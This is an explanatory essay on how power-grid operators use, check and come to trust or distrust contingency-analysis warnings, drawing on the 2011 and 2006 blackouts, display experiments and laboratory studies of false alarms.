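An operator who can't explain an unsolved contingency usually calls an operations engineer. The engineer can save a snapshot of the grid, load it into an offline program and try different assumptions. This takes time, and the engineer has to be available. In 2011 the western grid's reliability coordinator had no engineers on duty late at night or early in the morning. The blackout that September began in the afternoon, so the coordinator's operators could get an engineer to run studies.

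A snapshot study works well for checking whether a failure was numerical, because the engineer can change the solver or its starting point. But the snapshot comes from the real-time model, so a generator reactive limit missing from that model will also be missing from the study. A study based on the planning model may have the correct limit, but the engineer has to enter the day's outages and generation by hand.

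Offline studies can also add to what RTCA shows. The Imperial Irrigation District's next-day study for the day of the 2011 blackout showed that losing both Coachella Valley transformers would overload the Ramon transformer to its trip point and cause an automatic scheme to trip generation in Mexico. Combined with the RTCA warning that the district's operators never opened, this result meant that losing a single transformer could start a cascade.

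A neighbouring control room can offer a valuable second opinion because it has its own model. Anderson and colleagues describe an example from Ohio in June 2022, when a windstorm during a heatwave knocked out dozens of lines and substations. Operators at the transmission company and the reliability coordinator stayed in constant contact by phone, checking equipment ratings and comparing their pictures of the network before taking any action. Meanwhile, the company ran RTCA and offline studies. After tests of losing five elements together showed a risk of a cascade, the operators disconnected 500 MW of customer load in advance to prevent it.

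### Nomograms and operating guides

For the most dangerous contingencies, engineers usually do the calculations in advance and write operating guides based on them. These guides can keep operators from acting on a mistaken intuition. For example, an operator who sees low voltage may think to raise it by changing a transformer's tap, but this typically makes a voltage stability problem worse and may lead to collapse. Most US utilities therefore tell their operators not to raise voltage this way.

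A nomogram is a chart or formula, also computed in advance, that gives the safe combinations of two or more flows. Suppose flows A and B both supply a city. After the worst single outage, one bank of transformers would have to carry all of A and half of B, while the other half of B would take a separate 230 kV line. The bank can carry 1,500 MW, so the safe region is

A + B/2 ≤ 1,500 MW

| Flow A (MW) | Flow B (MW) | A + B/2 (MW) | State of the grid | Load on the bank after the worst outage (MW) | Result |
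|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 1,400 | As studied | 1,400 | Permitted and safe |
| 1,200 | 800 | 1,600 | As studied | 1,600 | Forbidden |
| 1,000 | 800 | 1,400 | 230 kV line out for maintenance | 1,800 | Permitted but unsafe |

From the forbidden point, the operator can get back to the limit by cutting A by 100 MW or B by 200 MW. The last row has the same flows as the first, so the nomogram still permits them. But all of B would now have to pass through the transformers, loading them 20% over their limit. RTCA would detect the overload if its model showed the 230 kV line out of service, but the nomogram can't, because the engineers who drew it assumed the line was in service.

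Engineers could draw another nomogram for that outage. But even a small network has too many combinations of outages to study them all, so engineers have to limit themselves to the likely ones.

Nomograms can also account for dangers that RTCA doesn't test, because engineers can base them on transient stability studies. An operator who follows a nomogram when RTCA shows no violation may therefore be right.

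### Arizona Public Service's manual

Arizona Public Service owned the 500 kV line whose loss began the 2011 blackout. The company had a state estimator and RTCA, but neither was operational. Its operators relied instead on a manual of contingencies that engineers had studied in advance, with a plan for each. The company wrote a new manual every year and usually updated it several times in between.

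Several generators were out of service on 8 September, and neither the manual nor the company's seasonal studies had covered the loss of the line together with those outages. The company was therefore unprepared for the overloads on the Imperial Irrigation District's network and for the large voltage angle difference between the two ends of the line, which could make the line difficult to reclose.

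The operators could have asked an engineer or the reliability coordinator for a study of that day's conditions, but they usually used the manual. A new study would have had problems too, because the company had trouble getting generator outage information from its neighbours. A working RTCA would have had the same problem wherever its model lacked live data from other companies.

Limits set in advance failed across the region that day. Western companies generally believed that operating only in conditions they had studied would keep them from reaching any limit whose breach could endanger a wide area. Losing the Arizona line caused a blackout even though the line was carrying 1,372 MW, well below its limit of 1,800 MW, and the main lines into San Diego from the north were carrying 1,302 MW against a limit of 2,200 MW. The inquiry concluded that both limits were invalid because the studies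 behind them had not properly accounted for lower-voltage networks and automatic protection.

The operators in the Arizona case used the manual because they had no working alternative, so the case is not evidence of distrust. Their company was already working with a vendor to build up its RTCA.

### Northern Germany, 4 November 2006

On 4 November 2006, operators at the German transmission company E.ON Netz judged, without doing the calculation, that their grid would be N-1 secure. About 40 minutes later, a cascade split the continental European grid into three parts and cut power to more than 15 million households. UCTE, the association of grid operators that coordinated the continental network, investigated and published its findings in *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*.

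A shipyard asked E.ON Netz to switch off a double-circuit 380 kV line, Conneforde–Diele, so that a new ship could travel down the river Ems to the sea. The company had done this several times in previous years, and it studied the request and found no problem. The shipyard then asked it to switch the line off three hours earlier. UCTE gives two accounts of what E.ON Netz did next. According to one chapter, a new analysis found no violation of the N-1 rule. According to another, the company thought a contingency analysis unnecessary and relied on an empirical evaluation.

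The accounts agree about what happened that evening. At 21:29, a calculation of the flows showed nothing over its limit. The staff then assumed "without numerical computation" that the grid would still be N-1 secure with the line out, although the company's rules required them to check. Their control centre had no automatic contingency analysis, so they had to start any calculation by hand and choose each outage and each line to check.

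The neighbouring company RWE did run a contingency analysis, just before the switching and again afterwards, and found its grid heavily loaded but secure. The analysis did not include the loss of lines inside E.ON Netz's grid. RWE and the Dutch operator TenneT agreed to the switching because their own grids would be secure. E.ON Netz's staff could easily have taken that agreement as support for their own judgement.

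E.ON Netz's operators switched off the second circuit at 21:39 and immediately received warnings of high flows on two other lines. UCTE's simulations show that losing either of those lines would have overloaded a third, Landesbergen–Wehrendorf, enough to trip it. The operators could have discovered this in the following half-hour by running a contingency analysis, but they did not run one. According to the company, they also did not know that the protection at RWE's end of Landesbergen–Wehrendorf would trip the line at 2,100 amperes, compared with 3,000 at their own end.

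The flow on that line rose, and at 22:08 RWE phoned to ask for urgent action. E.ON Netz's operators joined two busbars at the Landesbergen substation, expecting this to reduce the current by about 80 amperes. The current rose by 67 amperes instead, and the line tripped immediately. Joining busbars opens a new path through a substation. Whether this relieves a particular line depends on the voltage angles on each side, which are hard to judge by eye. UCTE does not count this mistake as a cause of the disturbance, because the grid was already insecure.

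The recognition-primed model fits these events well. The operators recognised a familiar operation, thought of one response at a time and imagined its effect. But this time, construction work had changed the layout of another substation, Borken, in a way that blocked some of the east–west flow. The operators also tested their judgement against the same experience they had used to form it, so the test was unlikely to reveal an error. They saw no need to use their software, and UCTE does not report that they distrusted it.

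### When a check only confirms what the operator expected

A substitute is most useful when its errors have different causes from RTCA's. Suppose a control room gets 1,000 RTCA warnings, 100 true and 900 false. A snapshot study that shares some of RTCA's model errors clears 855 of the false warnings and 60 of the true ones. A study with an independent, accurate model also clears 855 of the false warnings, but only 5 of the true ones.

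The snapshot study clears 915 warnings, of which 60 (6.6%) are true, while the independent study clears 860, of which 5 (0.6%) are true. The operator would hardly notice the difference in error rates, because both studies clear about nine warnings in ten.

How many true warnings an operator dismisses also depends on when they stop checking. Suppose there are three independent checks, each with a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a true warning. An operator who believes the warning is false may stop at the first check that agrees, and would then dismiss 49% of true warnings. An operator who dismisses a warning only if all three checks clear it would dismiss 0.8%, but would spend much more time on false warnings.

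Few control rooms could run three checks on every warning, so a reasonable compromise is to choose the check according to the suspected fault. If the operator suspects that a remedial action scheme is missing from the model, a phone call to its owner is better than another power-flow study. If the solver may have failed, a snapshot study is enough. The check also has to finish before the operator decides. Operators can usually delay a planned outage until it does. Waiting was possible both in Germany in 2006 and in Wyoming in 2025, where an offline study was still unresolved when the line opened.

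### How trust becomes selective

Operators may trust RTCA for some parts of the grid but not others. For instance, they may believe its results for their own 500 kV lines and ignore those for a neighbour's 115 kV network. This can be sensible, since the model is often worse outside a company's own territory. At RC West, the unsolved contingencies that weakened confidence were concentrated in one area.

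An operator's trust in RTCA may also depend on the type of violation. An operator can check many predicted overloads with simple arithmetic and so learns when RTCA gets them right. Predicted low voltages are much harder to check, so a correct one does less to build trust. The operator hears only about the false ones, when engineers investigate and find nothing. An operator could end up trusting RTCA's overload predictions more than its voltage predictions even if both were equally accurate.

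Control rooms also build priorities into their displays. In 2011 the western reliability coordinator sorted its alarms into eight categories, and only the top two made a sound. Alarms for circuit breakers opening or closing below 220 kV were in a lower, silent category. Operators need such a ranking when hundreds of alarms can arrive at once, but they also learn from it that lower-voltage equipment matters less. Part of the cascade in that year's blackout ran through a 92 kV network.

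Selective distrust is safest when operators discount only the results that a known model error affects. If the model omits a scheme that trips generation after the loss of line 1, operators have reason to discount the overloads that the scheme would remove, but not an overload after the loss of line 4, which doesn't trigger the scheme. However, an operator may remember only that results from that area are unreliable, and may keep believing this after someone has corrected the model. RC West may have had this problem, since its first true warning was of a different kind from the earlier false alarms.

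### How little anyone has observed

This account of selective trust is mostly inference. Anderson and colleagues write that practitioners know from anecdotes about operators' problems with trust, but that few citable sources describe how operators use tools in the control room. They expect that operators won't use a tool if its logic or display doesn't suit how they make decisions. This is plausible, but the paper gives no count of abandoned tools to support it.

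Simulators allow some direct observation of operators. PNNL has run mock emergencies in which operators had to work with compromised data, and their responses varied significantly, according to the Spokane Journal of Business article *Tri-Cities lab believes its pilot-like mock scenarios could help avoid blackouts*. Such variation would be a reason to be cautious about any single model of how operators think. In April, Fallon (2026), who leads PNNL's human factors team, described a project that uses the laboratory's Electricity Infrastructure Operations Center to train operators and develop good practice in control room design.

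In a simulator, researchers know whether each warning is true and can record how the operator responds, which is almost impossible in a live control room. But operators in a simulator expect something to go wrong, and a session lasts only hours, while RC West's staff had seen false alarms for two months before the warning that mattered.

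## Experiments on displaying contingency results

A better display might help an operator who misses a result or can't tell which of many results matters, even if the underlying calculation stays the same. Researchers at the University of Illinois have tested this mainly on engineering students, and PNNL has tested it on a few working operators. The new displays often helped people find the worst problem sooner, but helped them fix it less reliably.

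### What the usual table leaves out

*Visualizations for Power System Contingency Analysis Data* (Sun and Overbye, 2004) points out that when the usual table of results is long, it is hard to connect the violations with the contingencies that cause them or to see the underlying problem.

One weak line can fill the table with violations. If a line rated at 100 MW already carries 97 MW, every contingency that would add more than 3 MW to it produces a row. With 40 such contingencies, the operator sees 40 rows, although cutting the line's flow by 10 MW might clear them all. Forty rows about 40 different lines would look much the same at first glance but take far more work to resolve.

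The table also shows only the latest run. A row at 104% may have been there for three days because of a wrong rating, or it may have been at 92% half an hour ago and still be rising by two points every run, which is more urgent. The row doesn't show where the line is, or whether a relay would trip it at once or the operator would have half an hour to act. It also omits evidence for or against trusting the model, such as frozen readings nearby or an engineer's finding last week that the same row was false.

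Sun and Overbye propose a three-dimensional map that separates the severity of a contingency from the vulnerability of an element. In their example, 29 of the 241 contingencies tested on a 118-bus grid cause violations. The map places a cylinder on the equipment whose outage defines each of those 29 contingencies. The cylinder's height shows the number of violations, and its width and shade show the size of the worst one. When an operator selects a cylinder, lines connect it to the elements that would be in violation. The map shows where the affected equipment is, but the cylinders don't show how long a violation has lasted or how far to trust the result.

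### Ranking by a severity index

Software can also sort the table so that the worst contingencies come first. A common severity index adds up the loading of every line after the contingency, raised to an even power *p*:

S = Σ (flowᵢ / limitᵢ)ᵖ

The choice of exponent matters. Suppose contingency A would load one line to 130% of its limit and nine others to 50%, while contingency B would load all ten lines to 90%, so no line would exceed its limit.

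| Power | Score of A (one overload) | Score of B (no overload) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.94 | 8.10 | B |
| 4 | 3.42 | 6.56 | B |
| 6 | 4.97 | 5.31 | B |
| 8 | 8.19 | 4.30 | A |

Engineers call this masking, because many moderate loadings hide one overload. A higher exponent reduces masking, but the right exponent depends on the size of the grid. With 20 lines instead of ten and an exponent of 8, a case with one line at 130% and 19 at 50% scores 8.23, while a case with all 20 lines at 90% scores 8.61, so the harmless case again ranks first.

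Counting only lines above their limits removes the harmless cases. But with an exponent of 2, two lines at 101% would still rank higher (2.04) than one line at 130% (1.69).

A high exponent also magnifies model errors. In the earlier example of an outdated rating, RTCA showed a line at 112.5% when the true loading was 90%. With an exponent of 8, that line adds 2.57 to the score instead of 0.43, about six times the correct amount. A false violation could therefore stay at the top of the list until someone corrected the rating, and an operator might learn to skip the top row.

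### PNNL's test with seven operators

PNNL built a Graphical Contingency Analysis tool that shows the results on a map, and tested it in August 2009 with seven people from three utilities in Washington State (Greitzer, Dauenhauer and colleagues, 2009, *Experimental Evaluation of Electric Power Grid Visualization Tools in the EIOC*). Four of them were system operators, and the others were a chief operator, a senior operator who coordinated training, and a generation dispatcher.

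Each participant worked alone on a simulated grid with two lines already out of service. The worst contingency was the loss of both lines from Farlie to Grange, which would load the Baker–Amus line to about 170% of its limit. The participants had to recognise the danger and make the grid secure. One group had the graphical tool and the other the usual table. Everyone explained their thinking aloud, and two experts watched the recordings and rated how well each person recognised the situation, found the relevant cues, explained the problem and chose a remedy.

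Two experts rated both groups on four measures, and the group with the graphical tool had lower median ratings on all four. The difference was not significant in seven of the eight comparisons. In the eighth, one expert rated the table group higher at recognising the situation (p = 0.096).

With only seven participants, the experiment could hardly have shown a clear effect in either direction. There are 35 ways to split seven people into groups of three and four. Even if everyone in one group had outscored everyone in the other, an exact two-sided rank test would have given p = 2/35, or 5.7%, above the usual 5% threshold.

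One participant, who had the graphical tool, correctly identified the Farlie–Grange contingency as the worst and shifted generation to reduce the overloads, but the changes were too small. The contingency would still have loaded Baker–Amus to 150%, and it would now also have loaded another line to about 130%. The participant had avoided starting the fast gas turbines because, in their experience, operators who did so always got questioned about it.

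The other participant opened the table, found it unclear and closed it within seconds. This person never recognised the worst contingency. Worried about losing a large generator, they started two gas units and disconnected some load. Those steps made the grid more secure than any other participant's did. The participant already knew the simulated network, and later said disconnecting the load had probably been unnecessary.

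The graphical tool gave one operator a better picture of the danger, but choosing a remedy depended on knowing the network and on what the operator expected managers to accept. Greitzer and colleagues singled out these two operators because they explained themselves best and acted most decisively, so they may not be typical.

Greitzer and colleagues attribute the poor result partly to lack of training on the tool. They also note that most operators at the time did not use contingency analysis, and that the control group could not interpret the table correctly. The experiment thus compared two unfamiliar displays. Operators who have worked with RTCA for years might find either one more useful.

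The participants liked seeing the overloaded lines on a map. They asked for separate colours for voltage problems and overloads, and for a ranked list of the five worst contingencies. PNNL's *Changing the game in electric power operation* describes the tool as ranking contingencies from worst to best, so the version in the experiment may have lacked this feature, or the participants may not have found it.

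The same seven people also tried a display that flags unreliable measurements. The group using it had higher medians on all four measures, although the overall difference was again not significant. This test came second, so practice may have helped. The idea is still worth following up, since a display of data quality addresses an operator's doubts about RTCA more directly than a map of overloads.

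Huang, Chen and colleagues (2011) report in *Contingency Visualization for Real-Time Decision Support in Grid Operation* that operators in a WECC training class assessed PNNL's approach more favourably. Huang and Chen had helped develop the tools used in the 2009 experiment, so an independent trial would carry more weight.

### The Illinois experiments

The Illinois researchers used students, which allowed larger groups and many more trials. In the first experiment, reported in *Human Factors Analysis of Power System Visualizations*, Overbye, Wiegmann and colleagues gave 30 students a 30-bus grid. One group saw a table of voltages, another saw a one-line diagram (a schematic map of the grid), and the third saw the same diagram with coloured contours, like those on a weather map. After each simulated outage, the students had to acknowledge every low voltage and then switch in a capacitor to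 correct it.

The table group acknowledged the violations less than a second faster than the others but took almost three times as long to correct them. They had to find the nearest capacitor on a paper diagram taped to the desk. The contours gave no clear advantage on such a small grid.

Overbye, Wiegmann and colleagues (2003) ran a larger test in *Human Factors Aspects of Power System Voltage Contour Visualizations*, with 43 students and 26 trials on a 118-bus grid. The students saw voltages as numbers, contours or both. They had to click on the bus with the lowest voltage and then correct all the violations. When an outage caused more than eight violations, the contour group found the lowest-voltage bus in less than half the time the numbers group took, and with fewer wrong clicks.

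The numbers group, however, corrected the violations faster and with fewer capacitors, partly because the contours covered the capacitors in six of the 26 trials. A smaller gap remained in the other trials, perhaps because the contour display also took a quarter of a second longer to refresh. Showing both numbers and contours did not combine their advantages. Overbye and colleagues suggest using contours on an overview to find the problem and a plain diagram of the substation to fix it.

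Displays of power flows gave similarly mixed results. Wiegmann, Essenberg and colleagues (2005), in *Human Factor Aspects of Power System Flow Animation*, asked 88 students to relieve overloaded lines by adjusting generators. With several overloads at once, students who saw moving arrows solved the problem fastest. Pie charts of each line's percentage loading did not save time, but they cut harmful adjustments from 3.09 to 1.69 per trial. Students found the moving arrows the most tiring display when there were no pie charts, but the least tiring when pie charts were included. The arrows' speed showed megawatts, so arrows could move more slowly on a small overloaded line than on a large line within its limit.

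In a second experiment, 49 students had to find the buyer and seller in a power sale from the pattern of flows. Motion made them faster and more accurate at this, but no faster at tracing a path between the two.

A later controlled study of 30 professional research engineers, *Reevaluating Contour Visualizations for Power Systems Data* (2023), found that contour maps distorted the data and made it harder to identify values outside the normal range. The engineers were also less confident in their readings with contour maps than with glyphs, which are separate symbols for each data point. *Visualization Encoding Experiments for Power Systems Analysis* (Gruchalla, Molnar and Johnson, 2022) describes the test grids as an urban distribution network and a large transmission system.

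Contours can hide extreme values because they blend neighbouring points. If the colouring gives a bus and its surroundings equal weight, a voltage of 0.90 among neighbours at 1.00 appears as 0.95. The 2003 Illinois display coloured only the areas around buses already below the limit, which may be why it helped students find the worst one. A control room would have to test its own colour scheme before relying on either result.

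### Alarms, grouping and suppression

In the Illinois voltage experiments, the computer beeped until the student acknowledged the problem, so nobody could miss it. A control room can't sound an alarm for every violation in the list. If RTCA reported nine false violations in each five-minute run, operators would hear 108 false alarms an hour. But without an alarm, operators see a violation only if they have the display open, and in 2011 the Imperial Irrigation District's operators did not. A compromise is to sound an alarm only when a violation is new or has become clearly worse.

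Disturbances produce far more alarms. When an 85 MW generator on the Delmarva Peninsula, on the US east coast, tripped on 6 July 1999, about 85 low-voltage alarms arrived within two minutes. The operators shed load immediately, and Overbye and colleagues think the peninsula's voltage might otherwise have collapsed.

Grouping would reduce the 40 rows about one weak line to a single alarm. That alarm has to show the worst contingency in the group, though, and sound again when the worst contingency changes. Otherwise, if 40 contingencies would each load the line to 105% and a new one would load it to 140%, the operator would hear no new alarm.

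A delay filters out brief errors. If one run in ten produced a false violation at random, an operator would get about 29 a day. Requiring the violation to appear in two successive runs would cut that to about three. But the delay wouldn't remove a false violation caused by a wrong rating, because it recurs in every run. Results for a real danger may also vary between runs. Before the Wyoming disturbance, RC West's result for the critical line went from low voltage to solved to unsolved, and a rule that required the same result twice might not have raised an alarm.

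Hiding a result that staff know to be false removes the nuisance at once, but the overload may later become real. Suppose staff find that the 112.5% loading is false because it comes from an outdated rating, and they hide the row. That evening the total flow on the three lines rises from 180 to 210 MW. Losing line 1 would now put 105 MW on line 2, which can carry 100 MW. RTCA now calculates a loading of 131%, but the row is still hidden.

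It is safer to hide the row only while its reported value stays below a set threshold. In this example, a reported 125% corresponds to a true 100%, so the row should return at about 120%. It should also return when the network changes or the shift ends, and RTCA should keep calculating and recording the result while the row is hidden. An unsolved contingency has no percentage to compare with a threshold, so staff can only repeat the offline study at intervals. PacifiCorp's disabled voltage alarm had the same effect as permanent suppression, although nobody had judged those results false.

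### Short trials and long experience

These experiments measure how quickly and accurately people find and correct a problem they have just met, so they cannot show how trust in RTCA changes over months. The violations in the Illinois trials were real within the simulation, so students never had a reason to doubt one, and most had little experience with which to judge the display. Wiegmann, Rich and colleagues report in *Human Factors Aspects of Power System Voltage Visualizations* that the 43 students in one experiment were 21 years old on average and had taken an average of 1.6 power-system courses. The flow study ended with a recommendation to test practising operators as well as students.

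A simulator could include false violations. At the pace of the Illinois trials, roughly 25 an hour, a participant could see in under three hours as many as RC West's staff saw before the Wyoming disturbance. But the participant would have no other work to do between them and no real consequences to weigh before acting.

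## Experiments on false alarms and trust

Psychologists have long studied how people respond to warnings that are often false, though mostly with students in simulated cockpits and chemical plants. Ignoring a warning is sometimes the right decision, so it helps to work out what a sensible person would do before judging those responses.

### How often a warning is true

An RTCA warning is true if the contingency really would breach a limit, whether or not the contingency ever happens. Three quantities determine how many warnings are true. The base rate π is the share of all tested cases that are harmful. The hit rate h is the share of harmful cases that produce a warning, and the false alarm rate f is the share of harmless cases that produce one. The probability that a given warning is true, known as its positive predictive value, is

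πh / [πh + (1 − π)f]

Suppose that one tested case in 1,000 is harmful, and that the software flags 99% of harmful cases and 2% of harmless ones. In 100,000 tests, it would flag 99 of the 100 harmful cases and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of the 2,097 warnings, or about 4.7%, would be true, even though the software would classify 98% of all cases correctly. An engineer who looks at all tests and an operator who looks only at warnings can therefore form opposite opinions of the software from accurate figures.

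The predictive value also changes with the state of the grid. If a storm or a series of maintenance outages raises the base rate to one in 100, a third of the warnings are true, although the software has not changed. An operator who learned on quiet days to expect one true warning in 21 will then be far too sceptical.

In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) argue that operators can learn an alarm system's predictive value from experience, but not its hit and false alarm rates. In a grid control room, even the predictive value is hard to learn because the operator seldom finds out whether a warning was true.

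A designer can cut false alarms by requiring stronger evidence for an alarm, for example by reporting only loadings above 105%. Unless the model also improves, the software will miss more harmful cases. The table shows this trade-off for the software in the example, assuming, as is usual, that the evidence is normally distributed with the same spread for harmless and harmful cases.

| False alarm rate | Hit rate | Share of warnings that are true | Harmful cases missed, per 1,000 |
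|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 1.0% | 1 |
| 2% | 99% | 4.7% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 47% | 99 |

Operators would find the strictest setting much easier to trust, but it misses about ten times as many harmful cases as the middle one.

### When it pays to act on a doubtful warning

If acting costs C and prevents a loss L, an operator minimizes average cost by acting when the probability that the warning is true exceeds C/L. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026) used this rule as the benchmark in a laboratory experiment. Protection cost $5 and an unprotected loss cost $20, so protection paid whenever the chance of a loss was above 25%.

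For RTCA, the rule must also account for the chance of the contingency, because a true violation does harm only if the contingency happens. If p is the probability that the warning is true and q is the probability that the contingency happens while the action is in force, the operator should act when pq exceeds C/L. Suppose redispatch costs $1,200 for an hour and would prevent a loss of $1 million, so C/L is 0.12%. With p at 4.7% and q at 1%, pq is 0.047%, and it is cheaper to wait with a plan ready. If a thunderstorm raises q to 10%, pq rises to 0.47%, and it is cheaper to redispatch.

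A low predictive value therefore does not prove bad design. When the possible loss far exceeds the cost of acting, the best threshold may produce mostly false alarms. Operators then have to keep responding to warnings they know are usually false.

### Sixty-four false warnings in a row

RC West's staff had seen about 64 unsolved contingencies come to nothing before the Wyoming disturbance. Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple estimate of the chance that the next warning is true. It starts by treating every possible rate of true warnings as equally likely. After n warnings of which s were true, the estimate is

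(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no true warnings in 64, this gives 1/66, or about 1.5%. The contingency was an outage that PacifiCorp was about to carry out, so q was close to 1. Stopping the switching would therefore have been worthwhile if the blackout cost more than 66 times as much as waiting. At an assumed $20 for each of the 250,000 customers, the blackout cost $5 million, so a delay would have been worth up to about $76,000. Even someone who judged the new warning by the 64 false ones could have had good reason to wait.

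The figure of 1/66 depends on assumptions that are easy to dispute. If an engineer had expected from the start that 1% of such warnings would be true, and had given that expectation as much weight as 100 observed cases, the estimate would be 1/164. On the other hand, the 64 cases were probably not independent. If three faults in the model had produced all of them, the staff had in effect seen only three cases, and Laplace's rule would give 1/5.

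More importantly, the rule treats the next warning as the same kind as the earlier ones. The first warning on 13 November was for low voltage, not another unsolved contingency, and it came when wind generation was heavy and a 500 kV line was about to open. Suppose this combination is 20 times as common among true warnings as among false ones. The odds that the warning is true then rise from 1:65 to 20:65, a probability of 24%. Nobody knows the real multiplier, but it could easily matter more than the record of the previous two months.

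### The cry-wolf effect in the laboratory

People who have had many false alarms often respond slowly to the next alarm or ignore it. This is called the cry-wolf effect, a name that comes from a 1984 book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. Breznitz told volunteers to expect an electric shock, called it off, and found that a second threat frightened them less.

Later experiments varied the share of true alarms. In a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues, cited by Manzey and colleagues, most people responded quickly when at least 39% of the alarms were true, but slowly when only 25% were. *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) describes an experiment in which alarms interrupted 138 students during a demanding manual task. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded to roughly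 the share of alarms they expected to be true. The other 10% responded to all of them or none.

Matching the response rate to the alarm's reliability is worse than following a simple rule, even though it feels like a fair compromise. If 75% of alarms are true and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a person who always responds is right 75% of the time, while one who responds to a random 75% of alarms is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Matching is especially bad when true alarms are rare and important. If 10% of violations are true, a matching operator acts on 10% of the true ones, like the second of the two invented control rooms that each dismissed 90% of their violations.

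The students could do better only if they had a way to tell true alarms from false ones. Manzey and colleagues tested this with 256 people in four experiments, in which 10% to 90% of the alarms were true. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant while doing other work. In the first experiment, they could not check the alarms, and when half or fewer were true, most participants left many unanswered. In the second, they could check the underlying data, although this took time away from another task, and this cry-wolf effect was much smaller.

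The third experiment made checking more laborious, but the effect stayed small. When the fourth added another task, participants went back to ignoring alarms (Schuler, 2024, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*). If this holds in control rooms, a tool for checking RTCA results quickly would greatly improve operators' responses on ordinary days but help less on busy ones.

Laboratory results differ on how people respond to alarms they can't check. Most of Bliss and colleagues' students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, whereas most participants in the first chemical plant experiment either followed at least 90% of the alarms or ignored at least 90% of them. Bliss later reviewed several of his own studies and found all-or-none responding in up to 52% of participants who couldn't check the alarms, compared with at most 12% of those who could.

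### Responses to alarms and to silence

Joachim Meyer, an engineering psychologist, separated two kinds of response to a warning system. Compliance is acting when a warning sounds, and reliance is assuming that all is well when none does. RC West's staff failed to comply with a true warning in 2025, while FirstEnergy's operators relied on their alarm system when it was silent in 2003. In Meyer's analysis, a rational person's compliance depends only on how often warnings are true, and their reliance only on how often silence means safety. False alarms should therefore reduce only compliance, and missed events only reliance.

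Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students at the University of Illinois. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In 40 of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each, the gauge went outside its safe range, which counted as a failure. One group had no aid, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. One of these two alarms caught every failure but gave 32 false alarms, while the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

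| | No aid | Perfect alarm | Alarm with false alarms | Alarm with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response time to failures that set off the alarm (seconds) | 0.91 (similar trials, without an alarm) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′; 0 is guesswork) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

The students whose alarm was sometimes false took four times as long to respond to a true alarm as those whose alarm was perfect. They were also slower and less accurate than students who had no aid. They still agreed with 93% of the true alarms and only 35% of the false ones, so they had not entirely stopped believing the alarm. They seem to have checked the gauge before answering, which took time and sometimes led them to the wrong answer.

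Misses had no measurable effect on compliance, as Meyer's theory predicts. False alarms, however, also reduced reliance. The alarm with false alarms never missed a failure, so the students could have given the joystick their full attention whenever it was silent. But their tracking during those periods was worse than with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including that people notice a false alarm at once but may never notice a miss, so false alarms damage trust in the whole system.

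Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler tested Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*. Manzey and colleagues count the result among those in which false alarms affected both. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, gave student pilots a traffic alert and found that more false alerts lowered compliance but improved their flying. The pilots may have been able to ignore the traffic display while the alert was silent, as Meyer's theory would predict.

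A 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey found that people were more sensitive to misses than to false alarms. According to Schuler, participants followed about 25% fewer alarms without checking when the share of true alarms fell from 90% to 70%. Their tendency to assume, without checking, that all was well when no alarm sounded fell by as much when the share of silences that were safe dropped only from 98% to 93%.

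Ugarov and colleagues ran an experiment in 2021 and 2025 with 207 people, who, unlike participants in these other experiments, knew the exact error rates and did not have to learn them from a run of alarms. There was hardly any cry-wolf effect: 83% bought protection after a warning from a source that never erred, and 81% did after a warning from a source that sometimes gave false warnings. But false warnings made people trust the all-clear less. When a source that could give false warnings but could not miss a danger reported that all was well, 28% still paid for protection they could not need, compared with 5% when the source was perfect. After the all-clear from the imperfect source, participants on average put the chance of a loss at 21%, when it was zero.

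This suggests that experiencing false alarms reduces compliance more than knowing that they occur. The same participants also misjudged the value of warning systems in advance. When the danger was unlikely, they offered about 61 cents too much for a source that gave false warnings, in a task where protection cost $5. If the people who specify control room alarms make the same mistake, they will accept more false alarms than the warnings are worth.

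### How reliable an aid has to be

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined 35 results from 20 studies to find out when an imperfect aid is better than none. Schuler summarises their finding as a crossover at about 70% reliability. Above that, people on average did better with the aid than without it, and below it they did worse. Reliability explained 41% of the variation in the results, so the crossover is a rough average. Dixon and colleagues' two flawed alarms were 60% reliable, which is below the crossover. Consistent with this pattern, Bartlett and McCarley found in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* that aids that were 85% or 96% reliable improved people's ability to detect a signal.

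The 70% figure is the share of all cases that the aid gets right, in experiments where the signal was common, so it can't serve as a standard for RTCA. The software in the opening example is right in far more than 70% of cases, although 95% of its warnings are false. The experiments provide little evidence of how operators would treat such a tool over a year.

Schuler's own analysis of 22 studies separates alarms from silences, which is closer to the operator's situation. When the share of true alarms was 10 percentage points higher, the share people followed without checking was about 7 points higher and the share they checked was about 5 points lower. The two shares were equal when about 70% of alarms were true, and below that people checked more often than they followed without checking. The checking results come from only three studies, but they suggest that people respond to a poor alarm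 system largely by verifying its alarms, which is the desirable response in a control room.

Trust may also take longer to build than to lose. Schuler describes a 2022 experiment in which Hutchinson and colleagues had people classify underwater vessels with an aid whose reliability switched between 55% and 95%. People who started with the poor aid gradually used it more after it improved, but those who started with the good aid reduced their use by a larger amount when it got worse. An operations department that repairs a bad model may therefore have to wait, or show operators the improvement, before operators respond appropriately to its warnings.

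### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

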